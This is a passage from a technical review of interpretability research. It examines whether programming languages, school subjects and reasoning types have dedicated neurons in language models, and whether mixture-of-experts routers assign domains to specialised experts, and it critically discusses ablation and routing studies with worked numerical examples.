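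A practical test gives better support for concept layers. Yin and colleagues used the similarity of two programs' vectors to decide whether they do the same thing, a task called clone detection, which also requires telling unrelated programs apart. Llama performed best with vectors from layer 9, with an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.68 when the team simply asked the model. Qwen scored about 0.86 with vectors from layer 38 and 0.77 when asked. The team tuned the similarity threshold on labelled examples, which makes the comparison with asking somewhat unfair, but not the comparison between layers.

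For fine-tuning, the team trained only the parts of Llama that contain a language's neurons. They compared this with LoRA, a standard method that trains small matrices added to the model. Training on Python raised the Python score from 36% to 46% with the neuron-guided method and to 42% with LoRA. For JavaScript, LoRA did better, scoring 52% compared with 44%. Scores in the other languages fell by an average of 2.6% of their original value with the neuron-guided method and 7.0% with LoRA. But the neuron-guided method often trained far fewer parameters, which could by itself reduce forgetting. Training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters would show whether it matters which neurons the method picks.

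The last test was to write English summaries of Ruby code, after training first on Python and Java and then on Ruby. Restricting LoRA to the concept layers and all layers above them gave a BLEU score of 16.2, compared with 14.7 when LoRA was applied more broadly. BLEU measures overlap with human-written summaries. In Llama, these layers make up three quarters of the model, so the gain might come from leaving the earliest layers unchanged. Training only the concept layers, and only on Ruby, gave 13.1, compared with 14.8 for training more broadly on Ruby.

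### What does a code neuron detect?

A neuron that fires more on Java than on other languages could be responding to indentation, brackets, keywords, program structure or even subject matter. Subject matter is a possible explanation because Kargaran's texts were ordinary GitHub files, and people use languages such as HTML and C for different purposes. Gurnee and colleagues found that many code neurons do not fire inside comments, so these neurons don't simply respond to everything in a source file. But comments lack code's usual brackets, keywords and program structure all at once, so the finding doesn't show which of these the neurons respond to.

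For natural languages, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* changed the script or the word order and checked which neurons still responded. A similar test for code would change one property at a time. Java suits this well because its compiler ignores indentation:

| Change to a Java program | Indentation | Brackets | Keywords | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete comments and put everything on one line | removed | kept | kept | kept |
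| Replace each type of bracket with an invented word | kept | removed | kept | kept |
| Replace each keyword with an invented word | kept | kept | removed | kept |
| Shuffle the tokens within each line | kept | kept | kept | broken |

A neuron that stays active after the first three changes but not after the fourth probably depends on structure. One that stays active after shuffling depends on the tokens or the layout. Yin and colleagues ran similar tests by changing names and comparing languages, but they measured whole layers, and neither team applied such changes to its selected neurons.

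Some of these altered programs would be unlike the code a model was trained on, and a neuron might stop activating for that reason alone. JavaScript partly avoids this problem because websites often serve it without comments and unnecessary spaces, so models have probably been trained on a good deal of unindented code. Python is the hardest case because indentation is part of its syntax, so removing it also destroys the program's structure.

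## Do school subjects have their own neurons, as languages do?

School subjects should be harder to tell apart than programming languages. A biology question and a physics question in English share a script, a grammar and most of their common words, so a neuron for biology would have to respond to what the text is about. Armstrong and colleagues made the most direct comparison between subjects and languages by applying one method to both. They used three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have 939,008 neurons in total.

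### The same method for subjects and languages

The team sorted exam questions into quantitative reasoning (which includes physics and formal logic), biomedical subjects, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The first three groups came from MMLU, and the fourth from two collections of school science questions. The other set of domains was English, Python code, Spanish and Chinese.

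For each set of four, they ranked neurons by domain share and zeroed the top 2% for each domain. The table gives the damage net of random ablation:

| | Subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 0.60 | none | 0.65% to 1.14% |
| Average damage to the set's own domain | 0.121 to 0.181 (accuracy) | 1.82 to 3.37 nats |
| Average damage to the other domains | 0.031 to 0.076 (accuracy) | −0.060 to 0.006 nats |

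In every model, at least 99% of neurons had a subject share of 0.388 or less. A neuron with a share of 0.388, and the rest split equally among the other three subjects, is 1.9 times as active on its preferred subject as on each of the others. At the 0.60 threshold, it would be 4.5 times as active.

The accuracy figures are presumably fractions, so that 0.121 means 12 percentage points, because 0.121 of a point would be less than one question in most groups. On that reading, a subject set lowers accuracy by 12 to 18 points in its own subject and by 3 to 8 in the others. Armstrong and colleagues still call the subject damage matrix flat, saying that the elementary-science set harms every subject and that each of the other three sets harms its own subject about as much as the others. The averages fit this description only if the elementary-science set accounts for much of the own-subject damage.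 Either way, the subject sets are far less selective than the language sets, harming their own subject at most 2.4 times as much as the others.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much a language depends on a small share of neurons. Its introduction reports that 2% of neurons account for about 94% of the maximum damage, averaged over models and domains, but its results section gives 72%. The average is more likely to be 72%, because the higher figure is close to the result for Chinese in Mistral-7B alone (92%).

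Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that larger models depend more on their language neurons, because the average damage rose with model size. But each size comes from a different model family, and the three models' tokenizers split Chinese differently, so their losses per token are not directly comparable.

### Information that no single neuron holds

The models do represent the subject of a question. Armstrong and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations, and it identified the subject group with more than 85% accuracy. The task may have been easier than it sounds, because elementary science made up about 43% of the questions and the classifier could have recognised the style of the two collections the questions came from. Even so, it did much better than always guessing the largest group.

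A classifier can succeed without any selective neurons by adding up many small differences. Suppose a neuron's average activation on biology is 0.1 standard deviations higher than on physics. A classifier using only that neuron would be right 52% of the time. If 400 such neurons varied independently, their sum would differ between the subjects by √400 × 0.1 = 2 standard deviations, and a classifier could be right 84% of the time. Ablating any one of them would make almost no difference.

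*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) also found subject information spread over many neurons. It measured how neurons' activations correlate with one another on questions from ten subjects. The patterns for mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98 with one another, but below 0.95 with the pattern for law. The study then intervened on neurons one at a time in Qwen2.5-0.5B and found one with a disproportionate effect on science and engineering subjects. Its researchers call this finding preliminary, and a search through many neurons is likely to produce a few extreme cases by chance.

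### Is the comparison fair to subjects?

Domain share averages a neuron's activity over all tokens, which tends to give subject neurons lower shares than language neurons. Almost every token in a Chinese text is recognisablyChinese, but many tokens in a biology question are words like "which" and "the". Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on biological terms and 0.1 on everything else, and these terms make up 5% of the tokens in biology questions. Its average on biology is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145, against 0.1 on each of the other three subjects, so its share for biology is only 0.33. A neuron with an activation of 1 on every Chinese token and 0.1 on the other languages would have a share of 0.77. The lack of subject neurons above 0.60 therefore does not rule out neurons that respond sharply to biological terms.

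The categories may also be too broad. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) compared the names of school subjects with automatically written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features to find the features that represent each subject. Several of the best matches were much narrower than a subject, such as "Newton's Laws Applications" for physics and "Warranty Types in Law" for law. If neurons are similarly narrow, a category that combines algebra, physics and formal logic would hide them.

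The team also measured damage by accuracy for subjects but by likelihood for languages, so the sizes of the two effects cannot be compared. This probably doesn't explain the difference in selectivity, because in the distribution-aware study, intervening on LAPE's language neurons harmed almost only their own language even on a multiple-choice test.

### Subject neurons found by their effect on answers

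Ranking neurons by their effect on the answer avoids the problem with averages. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, did this in the chat version of Llama-2-7B, with questions from six high-school subjects. For each question, they estimated how much the probability of the correct answer changes as a neuron's value rises from zero to its normal level. They then multiplied this estimate by

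log(number of questions / (number of questions for which the neuron matters + 1))

This weight is higher for neurons that matter for fewer questions. With 552 questions, a neuron that matters for five of them gets a weight of 4.5, and one that matters for 137 gets 1.4. The team also removed neurons that mattered for more than 30% of questions. Many of these neurons promoted option letters or common words. About 13 neurons per question remained.

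Chen and colleagues report that neurons for different subjects form visible regions in the middle layers. Their maps plot each neuron by its layer and its position within that layer, but the position is arbitrary, because reordering a layer's neurons along with the matching weights wouldn't change what the model does. Only the neurons' concentration in certain layers is informative, and it doesn't separate one subject from another.

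Their other results agree with Armstrong's. The neuron sets for any two subjects overlapped at a rate of 0.35 to 0.49, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for any two of six languages. Switching off a question's neurons changed the probability of the answer to that question 5.6 times as much as the probabilities for unrelated questions in the subject data, and 36 times as much in the language data. This test is also weak evidence about whole subjects, because it shows that the neurons found for a biology question matter for that question, but not whether they matter for other biology questions.

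Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, selected neurons for each of seven tasks in seven models. The tasks were Chinese, American and Swiss law, medicine, school mathematics, physical common sense and translation. When they zeroed the 0.5% of neurons with the highest product of activation and gradient for a task, accuracy on that task fell to nearly zero in most cases.

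The effect on other tasks depended on the model. In Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, the other tasks were largely unaffected. In two Qwen3 models, performance on almost every task collapsed whichever set the team ablated. Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B were in between, and had selective neurons for mathematics but not for most other tasks. Some neurons were in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks, including 2,055 of 5,570 in Llama. The team reports that when they excluded these shared neurons from the sets, ablating the remaining ones harmed only the corresponding task in every model.

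These scores may depend more on whether a model gives a usable answer than on its knowledge. The common-sense test has two options, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would still get about half right by guessing. Several models scored zero after ablation, presumably because they no longer produced a valid answer. Random ablation raised Qwen3-8B's score on Swiss law from 14.2% to 43.6%, which also suggests a problem with the form of the answers. Two of the three selective models had low scores before any ablation. Gemma-4-E4B started at 2.4% on Chinese law and 0.8% on common sense, so ablating another task's neurons could hardly lower those scores.

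The legal tasks are the most interesting part of the results. Their neuron sets overlapped more than others, and ablating one set tended to harm the other legal tasks, although the three tests cover different legal systems and are not all in the same language. The medical and common-sense tests were also multiple-choice, so the format alone probably does not explain this. (A later section covers medical and mathematical neurons inside the experts of mixture-of-experts models.)

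### Mathematics in single weights

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, looked for individual weights that matter for mathematics. They scored each weight by its absolute value times the size of the input it multiplies:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

A weight of 0.2 would score 2 on mathematics if its input had size 10, and 0.2 on reading comprehension if its input had size 1. In each layer, the team took the highest-scoring weights for mathematics and removed those that also scored highly on a non-mathematical task.

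They tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Setting the selected weights to zero destroyed the models' ability to solve GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On reading comprehension and MMLU, it did about as much damage as zeroing random weights. Without the subtraction step, the method selected weights that were essential to all three tests. LAPE gave inconsistent results for mathematics. Multiplying the selected weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, improved GSM8K scores by 4% to 17%.

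This is compatible with Armstrong's finding that no neuron is specific to a subject. Even if a neuron is active on all text, some of its thousands of weights may matter only when the text is mathematical. The selected weights were spread about evenly over the layers, so they do not form a localised module.

The tests may exaggerate how specific the weights are to mathematics, because GSM8K requires a written solution, while the other two tests are multiple-choice and so less sensitive to general damage. A better comparison would be a non-mathematical task that also requires a long, exact answer.

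### Kinds of reasoning instead of subjects

The strongest evidence for separate neurons within English comes from Han and colleagues, who grouped tasks by the kind of reasoning they require. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and wrote each problem in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score was

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

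where the gradient is that of the model's preference for the original answer. A neuron that responds equally to both versions scores zero, however active it is. This removes much of what the two versions have in common, including their topic and format.

They took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative version, and tested the model on the other 45 tasks. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points:

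| Neurons from | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Setting the neurons to zero or to their average gave similar results. Shared vocabulary could explain part of the pattern, since the social tasks mention people and feelings while the physical ones mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues argue against this, partly because the three kinds of reasoning were not separate in GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of such words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. The language tasks still had their own neurons in GPT-2. A check of how similar the prompts were also suggested that vocabulary was not the whole explanation.

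These categories are not school subjects, and a biology exam could involve several of them. But the result shows that domains written in the same language can have largely separate neurons. Armstrong's team may have missed such neurons because they ranked neurons by activity or used much smaller models.

Zhang and colleagues' 2023 study of emergent modularity also classified neurons by function, using 576 tests of whether a neuron could distinguish two senses of a word, recognise a true statement or help with a task such as judging sentiment. In T5 and Switch Transformer, two older models, neurons that did well on one test were more likely to do well on others of the same type. Models with random weights did not show this pattern.

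Switch Transformer has experts by design, but T5 does not, so the team divided T5's neurons into groups after training, based on correlations between them. In both models, neurons with the same function tended to fall into the same groups. Disrupting the 3% of groups most associated with a function brought performance on it close to chance, and lowered it more than disrupting the same number of individually selected neurons. The groups' functions were largely settled after about 15% of training, while those of single neurons took until about 75%, so a rough division of labour seems to form early.

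### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues also tested whether the neurons for languages and code matter for mathematics. They gave each model 150 GSM8K problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the difference from random ablation in brackets:

| Neurons ablated | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
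| Code | 18.7 (−17.3) | 5.3 (−24.0) | 18.0 (−16.0) |
| English | 37.3 (+1.3) | 16.0 (−13.3) | 32.0 (−2.0) |
| Spanish | 32.0 (−4.0) | 29.3 (0.0) | 30.7 (−3.3) |
| Chinese | 34.7 (−1.3) | 19.3 (−10.0) | 34.7 (+0.7) |

Ablating the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than ablating random neurons did, even though the problems are in English. With 150 problems, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 4 points, so this effect is too large and consistent to be noise. The smaller differences are less certain, particularly because the team used only one random set of neurons.

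Llama is an exception to the claim that mathematics depends on code neurons rather than language neurons, since it also lost 13.3 points without its English neurons and 10.0 without its Chinese ones. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Llama saw more mathematics in Chinese during training, but they have no data on this. The explanation also fits poorly with the result for Qwen, whose developer, Alibaba, is Chinese and whose training text probably contains at least as much Chinese mathematics as Llama's.

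Other studies support the link between code and arithmetic. The two kinds of task shared many neurons in Han's models. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) selected neurons separately for sums in symbols, in code and in word problems, then took those common to all three. Ablating these shared neurons quickly destroyed the model's arithmetic, while ablating random ones had little effect. In a second test, which set the other late-layer neurons to their averages, a relatively small set of shared neurons recovered nearly all of the performance. Both tests left the attention blocks and earlier layers intact.

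Some of these neurons perform a specific operation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that the model uses for addition. With every other neuron in that layer set to zero, accuracy on addition fell only from 95% to 86%. The model used subsets of the same 28 neurons for calculations with cyclic quantities, such as hours, although it also used one other neuron for hours. A "mathematics neuron" may therefore be an addition neuron that is useful wherever a text requires a sum, including in code.

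Mathematics and code can share neurons even if models don't learn mathematics from code. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained with and without code in their pretraining data. In one model, the GSM8K score was 54.6% with all the data, 56.5% without code and 25.3% without mathematical text. In three other models, removing code changed the score by at most 3.3 points, while removing mathematical text lowered it by 16 to 24 points. Models seem able to learn arithmetic from mathematical text without code, and probably use the same neurons for code when trained on both.

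### Does the training text decide?

Armstrong and colleagues propose that a domain gets its own neurons only if its training text already differs token by token from other text. Chinese text consists largely of tokens that rarely occur in English, so learning from it mostly changes weights that English uses little. Over billions of tokens, this would produce neurons for Chinese. Biology and physics texts share most of their tokens, so learning from them would keep changing the same weights.

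This account fits their results, but they did not vary the training data, and they compared only four domains of each type. Han's results suggest that "only" is too strong, because social and physical reasoning tasks are both in ordinary English. The programming languages in the previous section also pose a difficulty, because Yin and colleagues found a set of units in Llama that mattered mainly for Java, even though Java shares many tokens with C++ and JavaScript.

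A model trained mostly on Tamil provides some evidence that training data matters. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, trained it from scratch on 50 billion tokens, 58% of them Tamil. They ran it on passages in Tamil script, romanised Tamil and English, and recorded the 20 tokens that activated each neuron most strongly. A neuron counted as selective if at least 16 of them came from one of these three kinds of text. They compared a preview version of the model with three sizes of Google's Gemma 4:

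| Model | Selective for Tamil script | Selective for English |
|---|---|---|
| Agaram 2.5B | 44% | 7% |
| Gemma 4, three sizes | 14% | 23% to 29% |
| Gemma 4 with random weights | 2.5% | 0% |

The result for random weights is close to chance. Tamil script made up 54% of Gemma's input tokens, and in a random sample of 20 tokens, 16 or more would be Tamil about 1.5% of the time. Training therefore produced most of the selective neurons in the other models.

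The dominant language in Agaram's training data has by far the most selective neurons, whereas Tang and colleagues found the fewest for English, the dominant language in LLaMA-2. The studies' different criteria for selectivity probably explain much of this difference, because the Agaram study looks only at the strongest activations and compares two languages instead of seven.

Kumaresan and colleagues point out that their model also differs from Gemma in architecture, tokenizer and other respects, so the share of Tamil may not be the cause. They did not test whether the models need these neurons. They compare models by how much Tamil is in their training data, whereas Armstrong's account concerns how different Tamil tokens are from those of other text. Tamil script is just as distinct from English in Gemma's training data as in Agaram's.

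A direct test would be to train two small models on the same English text, but give biology documents their own copy of the vocabulary in the second model, so that "the" in a biology text is a different token from "the" elsewhere. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, only the second model should develop neurons for biology.

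## Do mixture-of-experts models send each domain to its own experts?

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks the feed-forward blocks, called experts, that process each token, so researchers can record which experts handle which text. The first studies of whether each subject or language has its own experts had conflicting results, and results from 2026 still conflict.

### Counting where the tokens go

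Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, define an expert's specialisation in a domain as the share of the domain's tokens that the router sends to it:

specialisation(E, D) = (tokens of D for which E is among the top k) / (all tokens of D)

Each of OLMoE's 16 layers has 64 experts and uses 8 of them for each token. If the router ignored the text, each expert would receive 8/64 = 12.5% of the tokens in any domain. For example, 1,000 tokens of physics papers lead to 8,000 assignments in a layer, or 125 per expert on average. An expert that receives 500 of these tokens scores 50%, four times the chance level. The other 63 experts share the remaining 7,500 assignments, so they average about 119 tokens each, or 11.9%.

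The chance level depends on the model's design. Mistral AI's Mixtral has 8 experts per layer and uses 2 for each token, so chance is 25% and the highest possible score is four times chance. In OLMoE, the limit is eight times chance. As with neurons, a high score in one domain does not show that an expert specialises in it if the expert is used heavily in every domain.

To discourage the router from overusing some experts, developers add a *load-balancing loss*, a training penalty for distributing tokens unevenly. But the penalty applies to the training mix as a whole, so it hardly constrains where the router sends tokens from a small domain. Papers from arXiv made up only about 0.5% of OLMoE's training data, so the router could send all their tokens to the same few experts without making the overall distribution very uneven.

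### Three early models

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports which experts Mixtral's router chose for different parts of the Pile, a large collection of text divided by source. In every layer, the distribution of chosen experts was very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of mathematics problems had a slightly different distribution.

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, compared how tokens from several kinds of domain were routed in a model with 32 experts per mixture-of-experts layer, of which 2 are active. The model spread tokens from different sources almost evenly across experts, although one expert received slightly more code and another slightly more text from books. They found no clear division between Java, Python, Assembly and BlitzMax either. Routing differed more between natural languages. In TED talks translated into 12 languages,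 simplified and traditional Chinese tokens both went more often to experts 5 and 16, while Japanese and Korean tokens both went more often to expert 14.

The strongest preferences were for individual tokens. For example, the ending "ed" went to the same few experts whatever the word. These token preferences may explain the preferences for languages, since different languages mostly use different tokens. They may also explain why one expert preferred code, since that expert often received equals signs and line breaks.

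In OLMoE, by contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues found that many experts received far more or far less of particular kinds of text than expected by chance. One expert in the first layer received nearly 100% of arXiv tokens. In layer 7, arXiv papers and GitHub code often activated the same experts, including one that mainly handled measurements such as "GHz". General web text was spread much more evenly across experts. When the team applied the same measure to Mixtral, every expert was close to the chance level of 25%, so the two models do differ.

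| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token | Chance level | Preference by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 8 | 2 | 25% | hardly any |
| OpenMoE-8B | 32 | 2 | 6.25% | slight |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | strong for arXiv and GitHub |

Both teams suspect that Mixtral's experts are alike because of how its training began. Mistral AI probably used *upcycling*, which means copying the feed-forward block of an already trained model into every expert and then training further. Experts that start out identical may stay similar. Routing in OLMoE also settled early. After 1% of training, up to about 60% of the experts chosen for a token were the same as in the finished model.

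Upcycling cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenMoE was trained from scratch and its experts still showed little specialisation by source. The number of experts may also matter, since each can specialise more narrowly when a model has many small ones. But OpenMoE also differs from OLMoE in other ways: it has experts in only one layer out of six, keeps an ordinary feed-forward block active beside them, and scores barely above guessing on MMLU. The three models differ in too many ways to tell which difference is responsible.

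An even distribution over sources also doesn't prove that experts are unspecialised. If each expert covers a mix of narrow topics, as Lasy and colleagues expect, and those topics are scattered across the sources, the model will use the experts about equally for every source.

### The same sentences in 13 languages

Domains such as arXiv and GitHub differ in topic, vocabulary and format at once. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept the content fixed by using the same FLORES-200 sentences in English and 12 other languages. It tested OLMoE and three newer models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and GPT-OSS-20B.

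Translations don't match token by token, so the team averaged the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a sentence. This gives a distribution q over the experts. They compared it with the distribution for the English version using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(q₁, q₂) = ½ KL(q₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(q₂ ‖ m), with m = (q₁ + q₂) / 2

where KL(q ‖ m) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ). They then divided by ln E minus the average entropy of the two distributions, where E is the number of experts. Without this correction, layers where the router concentrates on fewer experts would tend to show more divergence for that reason alone.

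Suppose a layer has four experts, and an English sentence splits its routing weight equally between experts 1 and 2. If the French version has the same split, the divergence is 0. If the French version splits its weight equally between experts 1 and 3, the divergence is 0.5, and if it does so between experts 3 and 4, the divergence is 1.

Routing divergence from English was high in the early and late layers and low in the middle ones. This fits the three-stage account of ordinary models, in which the middle layers process meaning in a space shared across languages. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In Phi-3.5-MoE it appeared only after the first two layers, because the first layer sends every language to the same few experts. The team could not explain why that layer does this. OLMoE, trained mainly on English, showed the pattern for French and Chinese but not for most other languages.

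In the last layers, the router also tended to send most tokens of a non-English sentence to the same experts. The team suggests that English uses more experts there because load balancing on mostly English data spreads English tokens widely.

Languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to English had higher scores on Belebele, whose reading comprehension questions are about the same FLORES passages. In OLMoE, the correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in all the middle layers. In GPT-OSS, it was between −0.40 and −0.60. With 12 languages, a correlation weaker than about −0.58 is not statistically significant, so the GPT-OSS result is uncertain for any single layer.

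A correlation also cannot show that shared routing improves comprehension, because a language with more training text could have both better scores and more English-like routing. Related languages, such as Bengali and Assamese, are routed similarly even in the middle layers, which complicates the comparison. However, Bandarkar and colleagues found similar patterns when they measured divergence from Chinese or French, and they conclude that family relationships explain only a small part of the result.

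### Experts for mathematics and medicine

The same team looked for experts that are more active on a particular subject. They measured the share of mathematics or medical tokens for which each expert was active, and subtracted its share for the English FLORES sentences. An expert active on 45% of mathematics tokens and 10% of FLORES tokens would score 0.35. They scored experts for each non-English language in the same way, and called an expert multilingual if its score passed the threshold for at least one language.

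At a threshold of 0.3 or higher, no expert in any of the four models was both multilingual and specialised in mathematics or medicine. Bandarkar and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models separate language from subject skills.

The lack of overlap is less striking if few experts pass the threshold. For Qwen3, the team later selected 22 mathematics experts from the 3,584 experts in 28 middle layers. If 2% of the experts in those layers were multilingual, we would expect fewer than one to be on both lists by chance. The mathematics and medical texts were also instructions and questions, while FLORES consists of ordinary sentences, so some "mathematics experts" may respond to how a task is phrased.

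To test whether these experts matter, the team made the router favour them in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages. In most cases, they raised each chosen expert's router score z by half the standard deviation s of all the scores in that layer:

z′ = z + 0.5 s

In the other cases they forced the router to pick the chosen experts. They selected between 2 and 23 experts per model and task, using only English text. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over the non-English languages, on MGSM for mathematics and on a translated version of MMLU for medicine:

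| Model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Medicine, before | Medicine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4 | 78.0 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9 | 71.5 | 63.8 | 64.5 |

The gains are small, at 0.7 to 2.6 points, but appear in all six comparisons. Results for individual languages varied more. GPT-OSS's mathematics score in Swahili rose from 52.4% to 62.0%, while Qwen3's score in Thai fell from 84.8% to 80.4%. English scores fell slightly in four of the six comparisons. This supports the team's explanation that the models were underusing experts in other languages that they already used in English, although English also had less room to improve.

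Performance fell when the team favoured multilingual experts instead, or intervened in layers slightly outside the middle range. The team also tuned the threshold and the strength of the intervention for each model, which would inflate gains this small if they tuned them on the test questions.

### Switching off a language's experts

Ablation is a more direct test of whether a model depends on an expert. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, used it to study languages in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They first listed the experts that the router selected most often for each of ten languages. They called a listed expert exclusive to a language if that language's share of the expert's routing frequencies, calculated like Armstrong's domain share, exceeded a threshold.

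English and Chinese, the main languages in the training data, had the most exclusive experts. Swahili and Bengali, which have little training text, had more of them than well-resourced languages such as French and Spanish. All groups had fewer exclusive experts in the middle layers than at either end of the model.

The team then prevented the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers. The table shows the model's accuracy on MGSM in that language, and how often it answered in the language of the question, all in per cent:

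| Language | Accuracy before | Early experts off | Middle experts off | Late experts off | Right language before | Right language, late experts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
| Japanese | 85.6 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 74.8 | 50.8 |
| Spanish | 92.8 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
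| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 95.2 | 89.2 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

Switching off a language's early experts lowered the model's accuracy by 48 points in Swahili and 31 points in Bengali. The model often misread the problem, and it also did worse on a separate reading comprehension test. Without the late experts for French, it solved as many problems as before but almost never answered in French. Switching off one language's experts had little effect on the other seven languages, where average accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points and usually by much less.

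These results are good evidence that some experts are necessary for particular languages. They also show that an expert can be exclusive to a language without being necessary for it. English has many exclusive experts, yet switching them off barely affected either measure, presumably because other experts can take over.

The results for the middle layers are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues conclude that these layers work independently of language. But they contain few exclusive experts, so the intervention changed less there than at the two ends. A fair comparison would require switching off the same number of experts in each layer.

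The team also steered middle-layer routing towards experts associated with English or Chinese. On another set of mathematics problems, steering towards the English experts raised average accuracy over six languages by 1.9 points, and steering towards the Chinese experts raised it by 0.7. They report that steering works best between related languages, citing Japanese, which gained from Chinese but not from English. However, every score is a multiple of 0.8, which suggests 125 questions per language. The Japanese gain of 0.8 points would then amount to one more correct answer.

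### A standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) that specialisation is much less common than people assume. They studied OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and sorted MMLU's 57 subjects into nine groups, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each group and layer, they ranked the experts by average routing weight.

An expert was a candidate if it was among the top k in more than 80% of the groups. The team compared candidates on two criteria, high average rank and low variation in rank, and dropped a candidate if another was at least as good on both and better on one. They call the remaining experts the *standing committee*.

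Committees had between one and five members and received far more than an equal share of the weight. In layer 8 of OLMoE, two experts received 29.7%, compared with the 3.1% that two of 64 would get under an even split. The highest share was 70.5%, for four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek. The top experts for different subjects also overlapped heavily, with an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.87, which means two subjects typically shared seven of their top eight experts.

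In the team's layer-by-layer figures, committees received more than half of the routing weight in 10 of DeepSeek's 26 layers, 5 of Qwen3's 48 and none of OLMoE's 16. These figures do not support the team's claim that committees consistently receive the majority.

A bigger problem is that, by default, the team recorded routing only at the last token of each question. If all the prompts end with the same words, as multiple-choice prompts usually do, the last token is the same for biology and law. Routing depends heavily on the token, so we would expect a large overlap between the domains' experts even if the routing differs greatly in the rest of the question.

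The measured concentration fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.896 for OLMoE, on a scale where 0 means that all experts receive equal weight and values near 1 mean that very few receive nearly all of it. The coefficient would be 0.875 if every question were routed equally to the same 8 of 64 experts, so the last tokens seem to go to little more than one set of eight. Muennighoff's team found that general web text, by contrast, is spread fairly evenly across OLMoE's experts.

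A second test, on web text in ten languages, avoids the problem of identical endings. The team divided the languages into four groups and again found small committees in DeepSeek, which received 12% to 66% of the weight. But in the 14 layers they list, only 8 of the 28 committee members were also on the exam committee for the same layer. That overlap is larger than chance would give, but small enough to suggest that committee membership depends on the kind of text.

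The team also switched off committees in DeepSeek, one layer at a time. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% when the committee in layer 2 was off, to 9% for layer 10 and to 3% for layer 26. The share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to more than a third. Scores this far below guessing suggest the model could often no longer answer in the required form. The team acknowledges that it did not compare this with switching off random experts or equally active ones outside the committee.

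### Do the results conflict?

A layer can have both a committee and specialised experts. Suppose one expert in a layer is active on 80% of tokens in every language, and another is active on 40% of Swahili tokens but only 2% of other text. Wang's method could put the first on a committee, and Chen's could label the second exclusive to Swahili. In 75 of the 90 layers in Wang's exam tests, most of the routing weight went to experts outside the committee.

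The teams also compared different domains. Bandarkar, Chen and Wang all studied Qwen3-30B-A3B. In that model, the strongest evidence of specialised experts concerns languages, while the strongest evidence of shared experts concerns school subjects in English. Armstrong's team found the same contrast between languages and subjects in the neurons of ordinary models.

The two teams still disagree about subjects. Bandarkar's team found experts for mathematics and medicine, while Wang's team found that subjects mostly share experts. Bandarkar's team counted every token and compared subject questions with ordinary sentences, which probably exaggerates the differences. Wang's team compared exam questions with one another at a single token, which probably hides them. Comparing the same exam questions with one another across every token would avoid both problems.

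## What explains which tokens an expert receives?

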